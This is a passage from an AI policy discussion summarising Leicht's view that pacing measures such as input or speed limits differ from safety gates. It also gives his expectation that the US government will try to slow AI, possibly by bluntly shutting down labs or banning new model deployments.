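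The order also affects who will support the rules. Leicht separates pacing from safety legislation, because a government can slow AI down without imposing safety standards on companies, and some people who oppose such standards may still want time for society to adapt. They could support an input limit or a speed limit, but probably not a safety gate. He expects the US government to try to slow AI at some point, with or without a deal with China. If nobody has prepared a workable method by then, he thinks officials will use blunt ones, such as shutting down a lab or two or banning the deployment of new models.
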